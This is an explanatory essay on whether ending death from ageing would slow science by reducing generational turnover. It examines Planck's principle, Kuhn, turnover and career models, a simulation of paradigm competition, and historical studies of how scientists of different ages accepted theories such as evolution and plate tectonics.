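# Would ending death from old age slow science? Immortality, generational turnover and the Great Filter

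## The question and the ideas it rests on

Immortality here means the end of death from ageing. People would no longer grow frail with age, but they could still die by accident, violence or their own choice. Such a society would replace its members far more slowly than any society does now. Some writers fear that its science would slow down too, and they base a two-step argument on that fear.

The argument has two steps. The first is that science depends on generational turnover, the replacement of older people by newcomers, so discovery slows or stops when turnover does. The second is that a civilisation whose science stops never learns to travel between stars, and so never spreads into space. If every advanced civilisation ended ageing before it learned to travel that far, the sky would look as empty as ours does. Immortality would then be part of the Great Filter, which the economist Robin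 Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias defines as the sum of all the obstacles between dead matter and an expanding, visible civilisation. The second step requires discovery to stop rather than slow, because a civilisation that takes ten times as long to reach the stars still reaches them.

Writers have mostly stated the two steps separately. The Roots of Progress' essay *How curing aging could help progress* favours a cure, but raises the first step as a worry about what happens "when the rate of funerals plummets". The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more pessimistic in *Against Life Extension*. He thinks slower turnover is "very likely to slow the rate of social evolution and adaptation", but he also expects technology to keep changing ever faster, so he is not predicting that science would stop. Cotton-Barratt (2022) wrote *Against immortality?* because he had not seen anyone make the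 case against immortality well. He ended up unsure, and guessed that immortality may be desirable eventually but not yet.

Nielsen (2017) discusses an idea close to step two in the essay *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel*, which asks whether civilisations that last for aeons drift into stasis, and whether a younger species would notice them. But the essay is about the age of a civilisation, whereas the two-step argument is about the age of the people in it.

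### Planck's principle

Step one relies on a remark by the physicist Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory. Planck (1949) wrote in *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers* that a new truth in science "does not triumph by convincing its opponents and making them see the light", but because the opponents "eventually die" and the next generation grows up knowing it. This claim is known as Planck's principle.

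The German text of 1948, quoted in Today in Science History, is milder than the English because the verb *pflegt* means that a new truth does not *usually* prevail by converting its opponents. In a remark that the University of St Andrews includes among its quotations about physics, Planck also allowed for some converts, writing that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul".

Planck learned this lesson from a dispute about heat. He held that heat passing from a hot body to a cold one is fundamentally different from a weight sinking to the ground. The weight on an ideal pendulum swings back up to its starting height, but heat cannot be returned to the hot body without leaving some other change behind. A rival school, energetics, treated the two processes as exactly analogous. In *A Scientific Autobiography*, the book's title memoir, Planck complains that he could not make himself heard against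 the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach.

Planck turned out to be right, but the way it happened fits his principle badly. By Planck's account, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann settled the matter by deriving the increase of entropy from the behaviour of atoms, and Planck called his own part in the struggle "entirely superfluous". A better argument won, and Planck names no opponent whose death decided it. Planck had also been an opponent himself, on the wrong side of the debate over atoms, before he changed his mind. He thought the increase of entropy was a law without exceptions, whereas Boltzmann thought it was a law of probability, and for a time Planck was "to a certain extent even hostile" to atoms. Then in late 1900, aged 42, he used Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability to explain his own formula for heat radiation.

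One death in Planck's memoir did matter. The Berlin physicist Gustav Kirchhoff had expressly disapproved of Planck's 1879 dissertation on entropy and, as far as the memoir shows, never changed his mind. Planck took his place at the university in 1889, after Kirchhoff died.

The wording about funerals came later, from economics. In *Adage*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the quotation researcher O'Toole (2017) reports that the economist Paul Samuelson used the saying in 1975 and credited Planck. The 1976 edition of Samuelson's textbook has "funeral by funeral, science progressed", in a passage on how long John Maynard Keynes's ideas took to become conventional wisdom. "Science advances one funeral at a time", which many people now attribute to Planck, is a smoother version of that line.

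Samuelson's passage also mentions the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who had brought Planck's remark to a wide audience. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn set it beside a similar one by Charles Darwin, who did not expect to convince naturalists with minds "stocked with a multitude of facts" and placed his hopes in the young. Kuhn rejected the usual explanation of such cases, that scientists, being human, cannot admit their mistakes. He argued that no proof can force a scientist to switch paradigms, his word for the shared frameworks of theory and method within which fields work, because each side argues from its own premises. Holdouts trust that the old framework will eventually solve its remaining problems. Kuhn thought this same trust makes patient, everyday research possible, so he did not consider lifelong resistance a breach of scientific standards.

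Kuhn also did not think that new theories win mainly because their opponents die. He wrote that some scientists, especially older ones, may resist for good, but "most of them can be reached in one way or another". In his examples, Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory of combustion, but French resistance to the wave theory of light collapsed almost at once when Augustin Fresnel demonstrated a white spot at the centre of a disk's shadow, which one of his opponents had derived as an absurd consequence of the theory. Planck's radiation law also won over many physicists quickly. Copernicus's system, however, made few converts for almost a century after his death. Several generations of astronomers died in that time without settling the question, which suggests that deaths alone are not enough. Historians have since tested Planck's principle by checking who accepted new theories and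 at what age.

All of this concerns how existing ideas gain acceptance, but step one also needs a claim about who comes up with new ones. Kuhn wrote that the people who invent a new paradigm are almost always "either very young or very new to the field", because practice has committed them less to the field's rules. He admitted in a footnote that this generalisation "badly needs systematic investigation". For a society without ageing, "very new" is the more relevant part, since a 400-year-old can still be a beginner in a subject.

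### How far turnover would fall

People who did not age could still be killed, as a participant in the discussion under *Against immortality* pointed out. Naked mole-rats are in roughly this condition: they die, but their risk of death does not seem to climb steeply with age as it does in most mammals. *Five years later, with double the demographic data, naked mole-rat mortality rates* reports that the death rate of captive naked mole-rats does not rise as they get older, based on roughly twice as many observations as an earlier study by the same team.

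If 1 in 1,000 people of every age died each year, the mean lifespan would be 1,000 years, just as a die with a thousand faces takes a thousand throws, on average, to show a given face. Half of the people would die within about 690 years, and roughly one in twelve would live past 2,500. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and at half that rate the mean lifespan would be 2,000 years.

In a steady population of *N* people with a mean lifespan of *L* years, *N/L* people die each year and *N/L* newcomers replace them, so each year's newcomers make up 1/*L* of the population. That is 1.25% at a mean lifespan of 80 years and 0.1% at 1,000 years, a fall by a factor of 12.5. The share of people under 40 would fall by about as much, from half if everybody lived to exactly 80 to about 4% if ageing ended and 1 in 1,000 people died each year.

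The population need not stay steady, though, which complicates the simple version of the argument. *Population aging and endogenous economic growth* uses an economic model in which the risk of death is the same at every age. If *β* is the yearly birth rate per person, people of age *a* make up a share *βe*<sup>−*βa*</sup> of the population. The death rate does not appear in this formula, so lower mortality does not change the age mix, although it makes the population grow faster. Only a lower birth rate makes the population older. A constant risk of death is a crude simplification for people today, but it would be a fairly good description of people who do not age.

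The effect of ending ageing on turnover therefore depends on what happens to births. In one example, a steady population of 8 million has a lifespan of 80 years, and so 100,000 births a year. Ageing then ends, and 1 person in 1,000 dies each year from then on.

| What stays fixed | Newcomers a year | Population after 100 years | Population after 1,000 years | Newcomers' share after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
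| The population | 8,000 | 8 million | 8 million | 0.1% |
| The number of births | 100,000 | 16.8 million | 66 million | 0.15% |
| Births per head | 100,000, then rising | 25 million | 790 billion | 1.25% |

If births per head stay fixed, turnover does not fall, but no planet could hold the growing population for long. If the number of births per year stays fixed instead, young people become a smaller share of the population because nearly everyone born earlier is still alive. In that case the population levels off at 100 million, where newcomers are again 0.1%.

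Whether this counts as a loss for science depends on what newcomers contribute. If they matter because each brings a fresh mind, a society loses nothing as long as it keeps up its number of births. But if they matter because they displace the people who hold the posts and set the topics, what counts is their share of the population, and a society with steady births ends up in almost the same position as one with a fixed population.

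Turnover in a profession depends on how long careers last, not how long people live. A profession of steady size with 40-year careers takes in 2.5% newcomers a year. If only death ended careers, the figure would be 0.1%, a 25th of that. The Roots of Progress suggests, not quite seriously, a retirement age of 350 for influential positions. Starting at 30, and allowing for deaths along the way, careers would then average about 270 years and turnover would be a little under 0.4%. That is higher than 0.1%, but still only about a seventh of the rate with 40-year careers.

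### Four ways for a scientist to be old

When people say that old scientists hold up new ideas, "old" combines several things. Ending ageing would give a 300-year-old chemist the body and brain of a 25-year-old, but she would still be old in other ways. Her career age, the number of years since her first publication, would be about 270. She would belong to a generation that formed its outlook nearly three centuries ago. She might also run the largest institute in her field and control who gets the field's money, jobs and journal pages, which is known as gatekeeping.

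A commenter on *In Praise of Life (Let’s Ditch the Cult of Longevity)* points out that the outcome depends heavily on what "live forever" means, since holding people at a biological age of 70 would probably have a very different result. If science slows because ageing brains lose speed and memory, a cure that keeps people at 25 removes the problem, while one that keeps them at 70 makes it permanent.

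Long training is a separate problem. Darwin's naturalists were held back by a lifetime of facts seen from one side, not by failing brains, and a healthy memory would retain those facts even better. The chemist could escape this by moving to a subject she knows nothing about, as Kuhn's phrase about people "very new to the field" implies, but she would have to want to move.

The chemist cannot move to another generation. Fukuyama's argument rests mainly on this meaning of "old", although he blurs it. He lists rigidity of outlook among the "cognitive debilities" that come with time, as if it were a form of decay, but then explains it by saying that most people's outlook sets by early adulthood. His example is his father's generation, which lived through the Depression and the Second World War and kept its faith in big government, while the generation that saw Vietnam and Watergate lost it. Ending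 ageing would cure rigidity if it is a form of decay, but if early experience causes it, the chemist will still be rigid at 300. Nobody has lived that long with a young brain, so the question is open.

Power is the easiest of the four to take away, because rules can do it. Planck encountered it early in his career. His paper took second prize in a Göttingen competition where no paper took first, and he blamed the result on having sided with Helmholtz against Göttingen's own professor of physics, Wilhelm Weber. The judges would have had the same motive at any age. Retirement ages, fixed terms and a wider spread of funding all limit this kind of power without anyone dying, and a society without ageing might or might not adopt them.

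The four go together in scientists alive today. A professor of 65 usually has an older brain, a long career, the outlook of an earlier generation and a good deal of influence, while a postdoctoral researcher of 30 has none of these. If the professor is slower to accept a new theory, we cannot tell from that comparison alone whether the chemist of 300 would be slow too.

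## Arguments and simple models on both sides

No one has observed science in a society without aging, so both sides extrapolate from how scientists behave now. People who expect stagnation argue that established scientists seldom change their minds and control the funding, journals and jobs. They add that newcomers bring fresh training and little attachment to existing ideas, and that a society with few births would have few such newcomers. People who expect science to benefit point to the extra working years and the expertise that would no longer be lost to old age.

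### What turnover may do for science

If Planck's principle held strictly, every newcomer would accept a better theory and no established scientist ever would. The theory would then spread only as fast as people left the profession. With 40-year careers and equal numbers at every career stage, half of today's scientists would leave within 20 years, and half the field would then accept the theory. If only death ended careers, at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, this would take about 690 years.

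Hardly anybody believes the pure form, and a little persuasion changes the figures a great deal. Suppose that a fraction *k* of the remaining holdouts come round each year. After *t* years, holdouts make up (1 − *t*/40)*e*<sup>−*kt*</sup> of the field with today's careers, and *e*<sup>−(*k* + 0.001)*t*</sup> of it in the ageless society. As an illustration, these are the times until half the field accepts the theory:

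| Holdouts who convert each year | With 40-year careers | With careers that only death ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 690 years |
| 1% | 16 years | 63 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 14 years |
| 10% | 5.5 years | 7 years |

If scientists convert to a new idea at a rate of 5% a year, ending ageing lengthens the time to acceptance from nine years to fourteen, which few people would call stagnation. At 1% a year, it makes acceptance take almost four times as long. Much of the disagreement about stubborn old scientists therefore depends on the yearly rate at which they convert, and on whether that rate would fall as careers lengthened.

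Advocates of life extension think that minds change readily. Fight Aging!'s *Opposing the Argument that Increased Longevity Will Slow Progress* dismisses the inflexible old person as a caricature and argues that old people's worlds shrink because of frailty, which a cure for ageing would fix. A reader's comment under the article gives examples of people who changed, including Mikhail Gorbachev, a staunch communist who set off the end of communism in eastern Europe, and F. W. de Klerk, a supporter of apartheid who freed Nelson Mandela. These cases show that people can abandon long-held convictions, but not how often they do, since nobody lists the politicians who never changed their minds.

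Bioethicists writing in The Conversation take the opposite view. They argue that sharp brains would not be enough, because scientists of any age suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to interpret evidence as supporting it. A participant in the online discussion *Do Long-Lived Scientists Hold Back Their Disciplines?* guesses that ageing brains matter more than accumulated bias, but has no definite answer. If the bioethicists are right, a cure for ageing would leave *k* unchanged or lower it, because the bias would have longer to build up.

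The table also assumes that newcomers are free to choose their theory. Often they are not, because gatekeepers may prevent a young chemist who backs the wrong theory from ever becoming established. According to another participant in the same discussion, influential laboratory heads in neuroscience tend to become people everybody else working on their topic must collaborate with. Junior scientists, including those the head trained, then look for a subject that avoids conflict, even if it is less promising. Some of the loss is invisible because it consists of experiments nobody proposed. The study that prompted *Do Long-Lived Scientists Hold Back Their Disciplines?* fits this account, since it found that papers by people who had not worked with a star scientist rose by 8.6% after the star died.

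Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, reply that term limits, elections and movement between posts can renew a society without anyone's death. Universities already rotate department heads and many countries limit their presidents' terms, so such rules can pass. But a term limit needs the consent of people who would lose influence by it, whereas death removes a powerful professor without a vote. Consent would be harder to get in an ageless society, where those people would lose centuries of influence instead of a decade or so.

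Newcomers also matter apart from the people they replace, because they learn the latest methods first and have no earlier results to defend. Nintil's *Age and science* quotes a scientist who calls ignorance the great advantage of the young. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* quotes the sociologist Steve Fuller, who argues that breaks in human thought and action throughout history have "often required new generations unburdened with the experience of their elders".

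Life-extension campaigners answer that each new generation has to relearn what its elders knew, which takes up much of a short life. Outsiders to a field also need not be young, so a society with few births could still have plenty of them if its scientists changed fields often. Few scientists today do so late in life. Whether they would with centuries ahead of them depends partly on what they would have to give up and how long they would have to benefit from the change.

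### The stagnation objection and its critics

For the bioethicists in The Conversation, the one serious ethical objection to life extension is the lack of newcomers, and it applies only in extreme cases. They reject more familiar objections, arguing that very long lives need not become tedious, because people's interests change and memories fade, and that keeping a treatment from the rich does nothing for the poor. But they argue that longer lives would increase the population, so people would have to have fewer children to avoid overcrowding. Fewer births would drastically slow generational turnover, leaving society less able to adapt and its scientists slower to take up new theories.

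Their argument is sound for lifespans of a thousand years, but they go too far in adding that even modest gains in life expectancy would radically increase the population. If the number of births per year stays fixed, raising life expectancy from eighty to ninety eventually increases the population by only an eighth.

Gyngell (2015) argued in *The ethics of human life extension* that radical life extension could reduce a population's ability to evolve, both biologically and culturally. He expected a greater risk of extinction, damage to the institutions that support well-being, and slower moral progress. The article in The Conversation later developed the point about moral progress. Most people now think that earlier societies were badly wrong about slavery, and our society is probably wrong about something too. If people who formed their moral views a century ago still hold power, we may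 take longer to recognize our mistake.

The philosopher John K. Davis defends life extension in *New Methuselahs* (2018). Its contents, as listed in the Wellcome Collection catalogue, include a chapter on potential good and bad social consequences and another on overpopulation. Nicholas Agar, reviewing the book, thinks that Davis "notes, but downplays" the bad consequences. Davis expects long-lived people to build a society that is "wiser, more mature, less superficial, less violent, more informed, better educated". Agar distrusts such forecasts, recalling how plausible the worldwide triumph of liberal democracy seemed just after European communism collapsed. The same caution applies to forecasts of stagnation.

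In the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer*, Davis does list a society that has become "too conservative and risk-averse" among the harms that life extension might do, along with dictators who live far too long. He replies mainly by appealing to liberty. Following John Stuart Mill, he holds that society may restrict people's choices only to prevent harm to others, and he adds that not every harm is large enough to justify a restriction. He spends most of the article on unequal access and overcrowding and mentions conservatism only briefly.

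To prevent overcrowding, he would limit births rather than life extension, which would directly affect generational turnover. In the notes to an interview with Levity (2024), a podcast about longevity, he calls the policy "forced choice" because people would have to choose between extending their lives and having as many children as they like. He and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour had modelled life extension without such a limit, and found that with a life expectancy of a thousand years even a modest fertility rate could multiply the population tenfold within several generations. He also thinks it hopeless to expect space colonies to relieve the pressure in the first three generations.

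Forced choice would cause the same fall in births that the bioethicists argue would lead to stagnation, so Davis and his opponents agree about the demography. They disagree about what a society loses when newcomers become rare. Davis's appeal to liberty cannot settle that, because a person may think it monstrous to let people die to keep physics lively and still expect physics to slow down if they live.

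Han and de Magalhães argue on moral grounds that opposing life extension for fear of stagnation means using death "as a policy tool", when societies exist for the sake of their members. They also reject the factual claims that ageing has to make people rigid, that progress depends on biological turnover, and that the old must die to leave room for other people's creativity. They think education, health and an open society matter far more to innovation than lifespan does. De Magalhães has a stake in the debate as chief scientific officer of a company in the field and an adviser to a longevity fund.

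Han and de Magalhães' main evidence is that Germany and the Nordic countries have stayed highly innovative while their populations aged. This evidence is weak because scientists in those countries still retire and die on roughly the same schedule as elsewhere, and new ones replace them every year. It shows that a country can cope with somewhat fewer young people, but not with about a thirteenth of the usual intake. Their prediction that treatments for ageing will arrive gradually is more convincing. Societies would then see the effects of 100-year careers before they had to cope with 300-year ones, and could change the rules in between.

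Turnover brings newcomers into science but also removes expertise, so shortening lives would not necessarily speed research up. If people trained until 30 and died at 40, they would spend only a quarter of their lives doing research, and most of what each of them knew would be lost ten years after they finished training. Nobody proposes capping life at 60 for the good of research, partly for moral reasons but also for practical ones like these. Some lifespan balances the gains and losses from turnover, but there is no reason it should be 80 years.

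### What longer lives could add

In an essay on his blog, The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford argues that curing ageing would help progress. His first reason is population. He thinks progress needs more brains, and birth rates in many rich countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population steady. A cure would help for a while by lowering the death rate, but it would help permanently only if people also had more children. Crawford considers this possible if longer lives, with longer fertility, left room for both a family and a career. This hope conflicts with forced choice and, in the long run, with the limits of any planet.

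Crawford's next reason concerns the burden of knowledge. He suggests that if it takes ever longer to reach the edge of a subject, people with enough time could spend 30 or 40 years learning before they made a major contribution, and another 10 or 20 studying distant specialties. Breakthroughs often come from connecting such subjects, and short lives force people to specialise. A reader of Fight Aging! compares science today to *Groundhog Day*, the film whose hero keeps reliving the same day, because science loses people just when they have learned enough to make a difference.

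Longer lives could let people spend a larger share of their lives doing research. Someone who trains until 30, retires at 65 and dies at 80 does research for 35 years, or 44% of their life. Someone who lives for 1,000 years, trains until 30 and never retires does research for 97% of their life. If the same share of people became researchers, a population of the same size would have 2.2 times as many researchers at work at any moment.

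Whether that makes up for the lost newcomers depends on how much a newcomer is worth, which we can roughly estimate using the steady population of 8 million from the earlier example. If one person in a hundred becomes a scientist at 30, today's lifespans would give 35,000 working scientists and 1,000 newcomers a year. The ageless society would have about 78,000 scientists but only 78 newcomers a year. Suppose each newcomer, besides doing ordinary work, brings a one-off benefit from new ideas. For the two societies to do equally well, this benefit would have to be worth about 46 years of an ordinary scientist's work, more than a whole career today.

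The ageless society's wide margin assumes that the 500th year of a career is as productive as the fifth. If very long careers averaged half of today's yearly output per scientist, the break-even value would drop from 46 years to about four. At 45%, having more researchers would no longer give the ageless society an advantage. The calculation also counts every research year equally, although the ten-thousandth chemist working on the same problem probably adds less than the first. Extra researchers could outweigh the missing newcomers by a wide margin, but only if people stay productive over careers longer than anyone has yet had.

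Despite these gains, Crawford calls the net effect unclear. He grants that the "old guard" problem is real and says that society would need new mechanisms to deal with it. One is his half-serious retirement age of 350, which he would apply only to influential positions. If everybody had to leave research at 350, then in a society where 1 person in 1,000 dies each year, only 27% of people would be of working age for a scientist, far below today's 44%. The retirement age would have to be about 630 to match today's share. Limiting the rule to influential positions avoids this loss, because retired directors could still pursue their own ideas, though other researchers could ignore them.

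His last reason is that people who expect to live for centuries would care more about the distant future, because they would be around to see it. One reader of the essay thought that researchers might take on riskier projects, knowing that they had time to recover from a failure, and might also be more careful, because a reputation for shoddy work would follow them for longer. Another reader thought that powerful scientists would be less likely to keep defending failing theories. At present, a scientist in that position has a declining mind and few years left, so it makes sense to fight "a rearguard action until retirement". With a good brain and another century to live, the same scientist would see that the defence was bound to fail and would go back to learning.

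### When starting again pays

We can work this last idea out as an illustration. A scientist who produces one unit of work a year has *T* working years left. Switching to a better approach costs *c* years without output, after which yearly output is higher by a fraction *g*. Staying put yields *T* units, and switching yields (*T* − *c*)(1 + *g*). Switching pays if

*T* > *c*(1 + *g*)/*g*.

With *c* = 5 and *g* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 5 × 1.2/0.2 = 30. A switch that costs five years and raises output by a fifth therefore pays only with more than 30 years left, which for someone retiring at 65 means before the age of 35. We can also turn the formula round and ask how large the improvement has to be. The answer is *c*/(*T* − *c*), and it grows quickly towards the end of a career:

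| Scientist | Working years left | Smallest gain that repays five lost years |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, retiring at 65 | 35 | 17% |
| Aged 40 | 25 | 25% |
| Aged 50 | 15 | 50% |
| Aged 55 | 10 | 100% |
| Aged 60 | 5 | No gain is enough |
| Ageless, never retiring | 1,000 on average | 0.5% |

On these figures, a 55-year-old professor has good reason to ignore a new method that is 50% better than the old one, because they would lose more by learning it than they would gain before retiring. This kind of resistance would vanish if careers had no end, even if people's characters didn't change. To the extent that older scientists resist new ideas for this reason, their behavior is a poor guide to how ageless scientists would behave.

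However, the example assumes that people care as much about work they will do in 300 years as about this year's. If they discount future output by 3% a year, the ageless scientist needs a gain of about 17%, rather than 0.5%, to justify switching. A 50-year-old today with the same discount rate would need 62%, so a longer career still helps, but far less than the table suggests. A long future also makes switching less urgent. The 30-year-old in the example has five years in which to make the switch worthwhile, while an ageless colleague can wait for others to try the new approach first. If everyone waits, very few people will develop it.

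Scientists with power can lose by switching to a better approach, however long their careers. Suppose the head of a large institute owes her grants and students to her standing in the old approach, and losing that standing would permanently cut her output by 30%. Switching to an approach that is 20% better would then leave her with 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 of her previous output, and a longer career would only increase her total loss. Scientists without an institute have an incentive to switch, which is another reason to separate influence from research.

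Pride distorts a scientist's estimate of *g*, which the formula assumes the scientist knows. In a real dispute, people disagree about the value of *g*. Someone who has spent 40 years on a theory may sincerely believe that its rival is worse, and would then see no reason to switch, however long their horizon. Kuhn's holdouts were in this position because they expected the old framework to solve its remaining problems eventually. More time might even make such people more patient, since someone with centuries ahead can wait much longer for a theory to succeed.

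This calculation depends on whether people lose flexibility through ageing or through learning. If an ageing brain is the cause, it raises *c*, because a 60-year-old needs longer to master a new subject, and a cure would bring *c* back down. But the time lost in switching hardly matters to someone with 1,000 years left, for whom a 20% improvement would make up for as many as 166 lost years. If learning is the cause, it distorts people's estimate of *g* instead, because they come to see every problem through the theory they know, and neither a young brain nor a long future corrects that. One participant in the discussion of Crawford's essay suspected that closed-mindedness has both social and physiological causes, but did not know how much weight to give each.

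### A simulation of scientific revolutions

All these calculations treat scientists individually, but a scientist's choice of theory depends heavily on what other scientists choose. Sterman and Wittenberg built a computer model, based on Kuhn's account, in which paradigms compete for scientists. They described it in *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (1993) and in a 1999 article, *Path Dependence, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution*.

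Each paradigm in the model has its own community of scientists, who solve puzzles that get harder as they go along. Sterman and Wittenberg set the average difficulty of these puzzles equal to the number already solved divided by a constant *C*, which stands for how much the paradigm can explain. A strong theory has a large *C* and stays easy to apply for longer. If a puzzle goes unsolved for long enough, the scientists start to regard it as an anomaly.

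The community also has a level of confidence in its paradigm, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Solved puzzles raise confidence and anomalies lower it. Falling confidence makes scientists quicker to see anomalies, which lowers confidence further. Unhappy scientists defect to rival paradigms or found new ones, which start with five members and a confidence of 0.5. Large paradigms attract more of the defectors, because Sterman and Wittenberg assume that they get more funding, train more students and have more say over who gets tenure. The model therefore includes gatekeeping, but by communities rather than by old people.

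In one run of the simulation, a new paradigm appeared around year 566 and dominated the field by about 625. A challenger that appeared around 750 died out within a few years. Confidence in the dominant paradigm fell only when it had used up its easy puzzles and run out of things it could explain. By 850 it was in crisis, after dominating for about two centuries, or several working lifetimes.

Sterman and Wittenberg then pooled 57 runs of 2,000 simulated years each. Of the 1,026 new paradigms they analysed, 350 became dominant. Whether a paradigm succeeded depended mostly on the state of the field when it appeared. By the equation they fitted to the results, a newcomer of average merit whose only rival is the reigning paradigm has an 89% chance of taking over if confidence in the old one is 0.5, and 17% if it is 1. The newcomer's merit, *C*, matters far less. With confidence in the old paradigm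 at 0.8, raising *C* from almost nothing to its maximum lifts the chance only from about 41% to 54%, and the effect of *C* was not statistically significant. In another case, two rivals appeared four years apart during the same crisis. The later one could have explained 13% more, but the earlier one had a small lead in solved puzzles and took over the whole field.

Among the simulated paradigms that won, those that appeared while confidence in the old theory was still above 0.8 tended to last longer than equally powerful ones that appeared during a crisis. The paradigms that appeared at high confidence had few supporters at first, and those supporters had years to work out the theory before many others joined. When confidence had dropped below 0.4, a new paradigm gained recruits at once, but they stretched the theory too far too soon, and it often collapsed with most of its potential unused.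 In the simulation, then, some resistance from an established community helped new ideas, and a field that dropped its theories at the first sign of trouble would not necessarily learn faster.

The simulation doesn't show what happens when turnover ends, because Sterman and Wittenberg never varied turnover. They kept the number of scientists constant, with young entrants exactly balancing retirements, and changed only *C* and the random numbers that determine when new paradigms appear. Paradigms would probably still replace one another if nobody retired, since all the scientists in a failing paradigm can defect. But this follows from an assumption that a believer in Planck's principle would reject. In the model, confidence in a paradigm belongs to the community as a whole, so a scientist with 40 years invested in a theory abandons it as readily as one who joined last year. Testing the effect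 of immortality would require giving the simulated scientists ages and letting their willingness to defect change with career age, using rates measured in real disputes.

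## Historical studies of who accepted new theories

Several researchers have taken a theory that eventually won, used scientists' writings to work out when each of them accepted it, and checked whether younger scientists did so before older ones. If Planck's principle is right, age should predict acceptance well, and most older scientists should reject the theory until they die.

### Darwin's theory in Britain

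In an early test, published in *Science* as *Planck's Principle*, Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) determined when British scientists who were working in 1859, the year Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, came to accept that species evolve. The great majority had accepted it by 1869, and among them age in 1859 made no difference to how soon they did. The minority who had not accepted it by then were almost ten years older on average.

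Even a ten-year gap in average age between holdouts and accepters would not help much in guessing who held out. Suppose that one scientist in five held out and that ages in the whole group had a standard deviation of 13 years. Age would then account for 0.2 × 0.8 × (10/13)², or about 9%, of the variation in who held out.

Wray, in *Reflections on Method in Philosophy of Science*, concludes from the 1978 result that Planck's principle is a myth. That is too strong, because the last holdouts were older. Levin, Stephan and Walker returned to the question in *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995). According to Fischer, in *Max Planck on innovation and age*, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence. The 1978 and 1995 studies cover the same theory and the same ten years, so they are evidence about only one episode.

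Wray also points out that Hull and his colleagues tested acceptance of evolution, not of natural selection, the mechanism Darwin proposed for it. Biologists accepted evolution much sooner. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, thought that Darwin's book had convinced most eminent scientists in less than eight years. In 1868 Thomas Huxley congratulated Darwin on living to see his ideas triumph, although Huxley had not committed himself to several parts of the theory. Biologists did not generally accept natural selection until the 1930s and 1940s, when they combined it with genetics. By then, everyone who had judged the *Origin* as an adult in 1859 was dead. Their deaths had not settled the matter, because many biologists who grew up with Darwin's book doubted natural selection until they had better evidence.

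### Plate tectonics

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea, often with hostility. British geophysicists revived interest in drift in the 1950s, and in 1966 and 1967 new findings about sea-floor magnetism and earthquakes persuaded many geologists that the crust moves. By the early 1970s the great majority accepted plate tectonics, the theory that large plates of crust move slowly over the mantle.

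Messeri (1988) studied this change in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*. He read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists active in the 1960s and early 1970s, and dated each one's acceptance to the year they began doing research that assumed the crust moves. He also recorded their career ages, research interests and career histories, so that he could separate the effect of age from those of specialism and eminence.

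Older scientists tended to convert first. Scientists who had adopted the new approach by 1963 had careers on average 19 years longer than those who had not, and for those who adopted it in 1964 the gap was 23 years. The gap began to narrow only in 1966, as opinion in the field shifted, and then reversed, with younger scientists becoming more likely to convert.

Messeri explains the reversal by risk. While most of a field regards a theory as heresy, supporting it can end a scientist's career, and established scientists are best placed to take that risk. The geologist Harry Hess, for example, was already distinguished when he became an early advocate of a moving sea floor. Once the theory is respectable, supporting it carries little risk, and the greater openness of the young starts to show. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* gives a similar reason, that older scholars had better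 job security.

Messeri's early gaps are based on few people, because hardly any of his 96 scientists had converted before 1966. His sample was also North American, and according to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, Americans were the most hostile to drift and Europeans less so. Few North American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere, and drift explained things they were not trying to explain. We therefore cannot assume that European geologists of different ages would have converted in the same order.

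If Messeri is right about risk, longer careers could help unorthodox ideas, because more scientists would have secure posts. But his explanation also implies that young scientists kept quiet about ideas their seniors disliked, which is a form of gatekeeping. In an ageless society, junior scientists might have to keep quiet for much longer.

Geologists quickly abandoned what their teachers had taught them once the evidence came in. The physicist James Trefil says they gave up the idea of a fixed Earth in less than five years. Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in the change, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that most scientists adopted the theory before anyone had demonstrated it. He and his colleagues adopted it because, overall, it accounted well for their measurements. Researchers set aside major observations that still seemed to contradict it until they could find out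 why.

If we count from 1912, however, acceptance took more than 50 years, longer than a career. Most of the geologists who attacked Wegener in the 1920s had retired or died by 1966. Their successors still believed in fixed continents because their teachers and textbooks had taught them to. Students learn whatever their teachers accept, whereas Planck assumed that the next generation grows up familiar with the new idea. The geologists of the 1920s also had some good reasons to reject Wegener's theory. Trefil notes that it included false claims, for example that the average height of the continents would increase over time, and that it lacked a mechanism for moving them, which plate tectonics later supplied.

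### Oxygen, economic history and biomedicine

Antoine Lavoisier, who replaced the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston with one based on oxygen, expected the young to accept his ideas first. In a passage quoted by Nintil, he observed with satisfaction that young people were beginning to study chemistry without prejudice. McCann, in a study summarised by Messeri, checked which theory scientific papers used between 1760 and 1795. Over the whole period, younger authors were more likely to use the oxygen theory. But the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier, and the young moved ahead only after 1785, when most of the field was converting. Messeri found the same order among geologists nearly two centuries later.

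McCann also compared Britain and France, and this evidence supports the fear of stagnation. The average age of French chemists was falling at the time, while that of British scientists was rising. McCann argues that the ageing of the British community slowed acceptance of the oxygen theory among British scientists of every age. If so, comparing young and old scientists within one country underestimates the effect of turnover, because everyone in an ageing field becomes slower to accept new theories. But the comparison involves only two countries, and they differed in other ways. For example, Lavoisier worked in Paris, while the most famous defender of phlogiston, Joseph Priestley, was British.

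Diamond, one of Hull's co-authors, tested the principle on his own discipline in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980). Cliometrics is the use of economic theory and statistics to study economic history. He again found that age was a weak factor.

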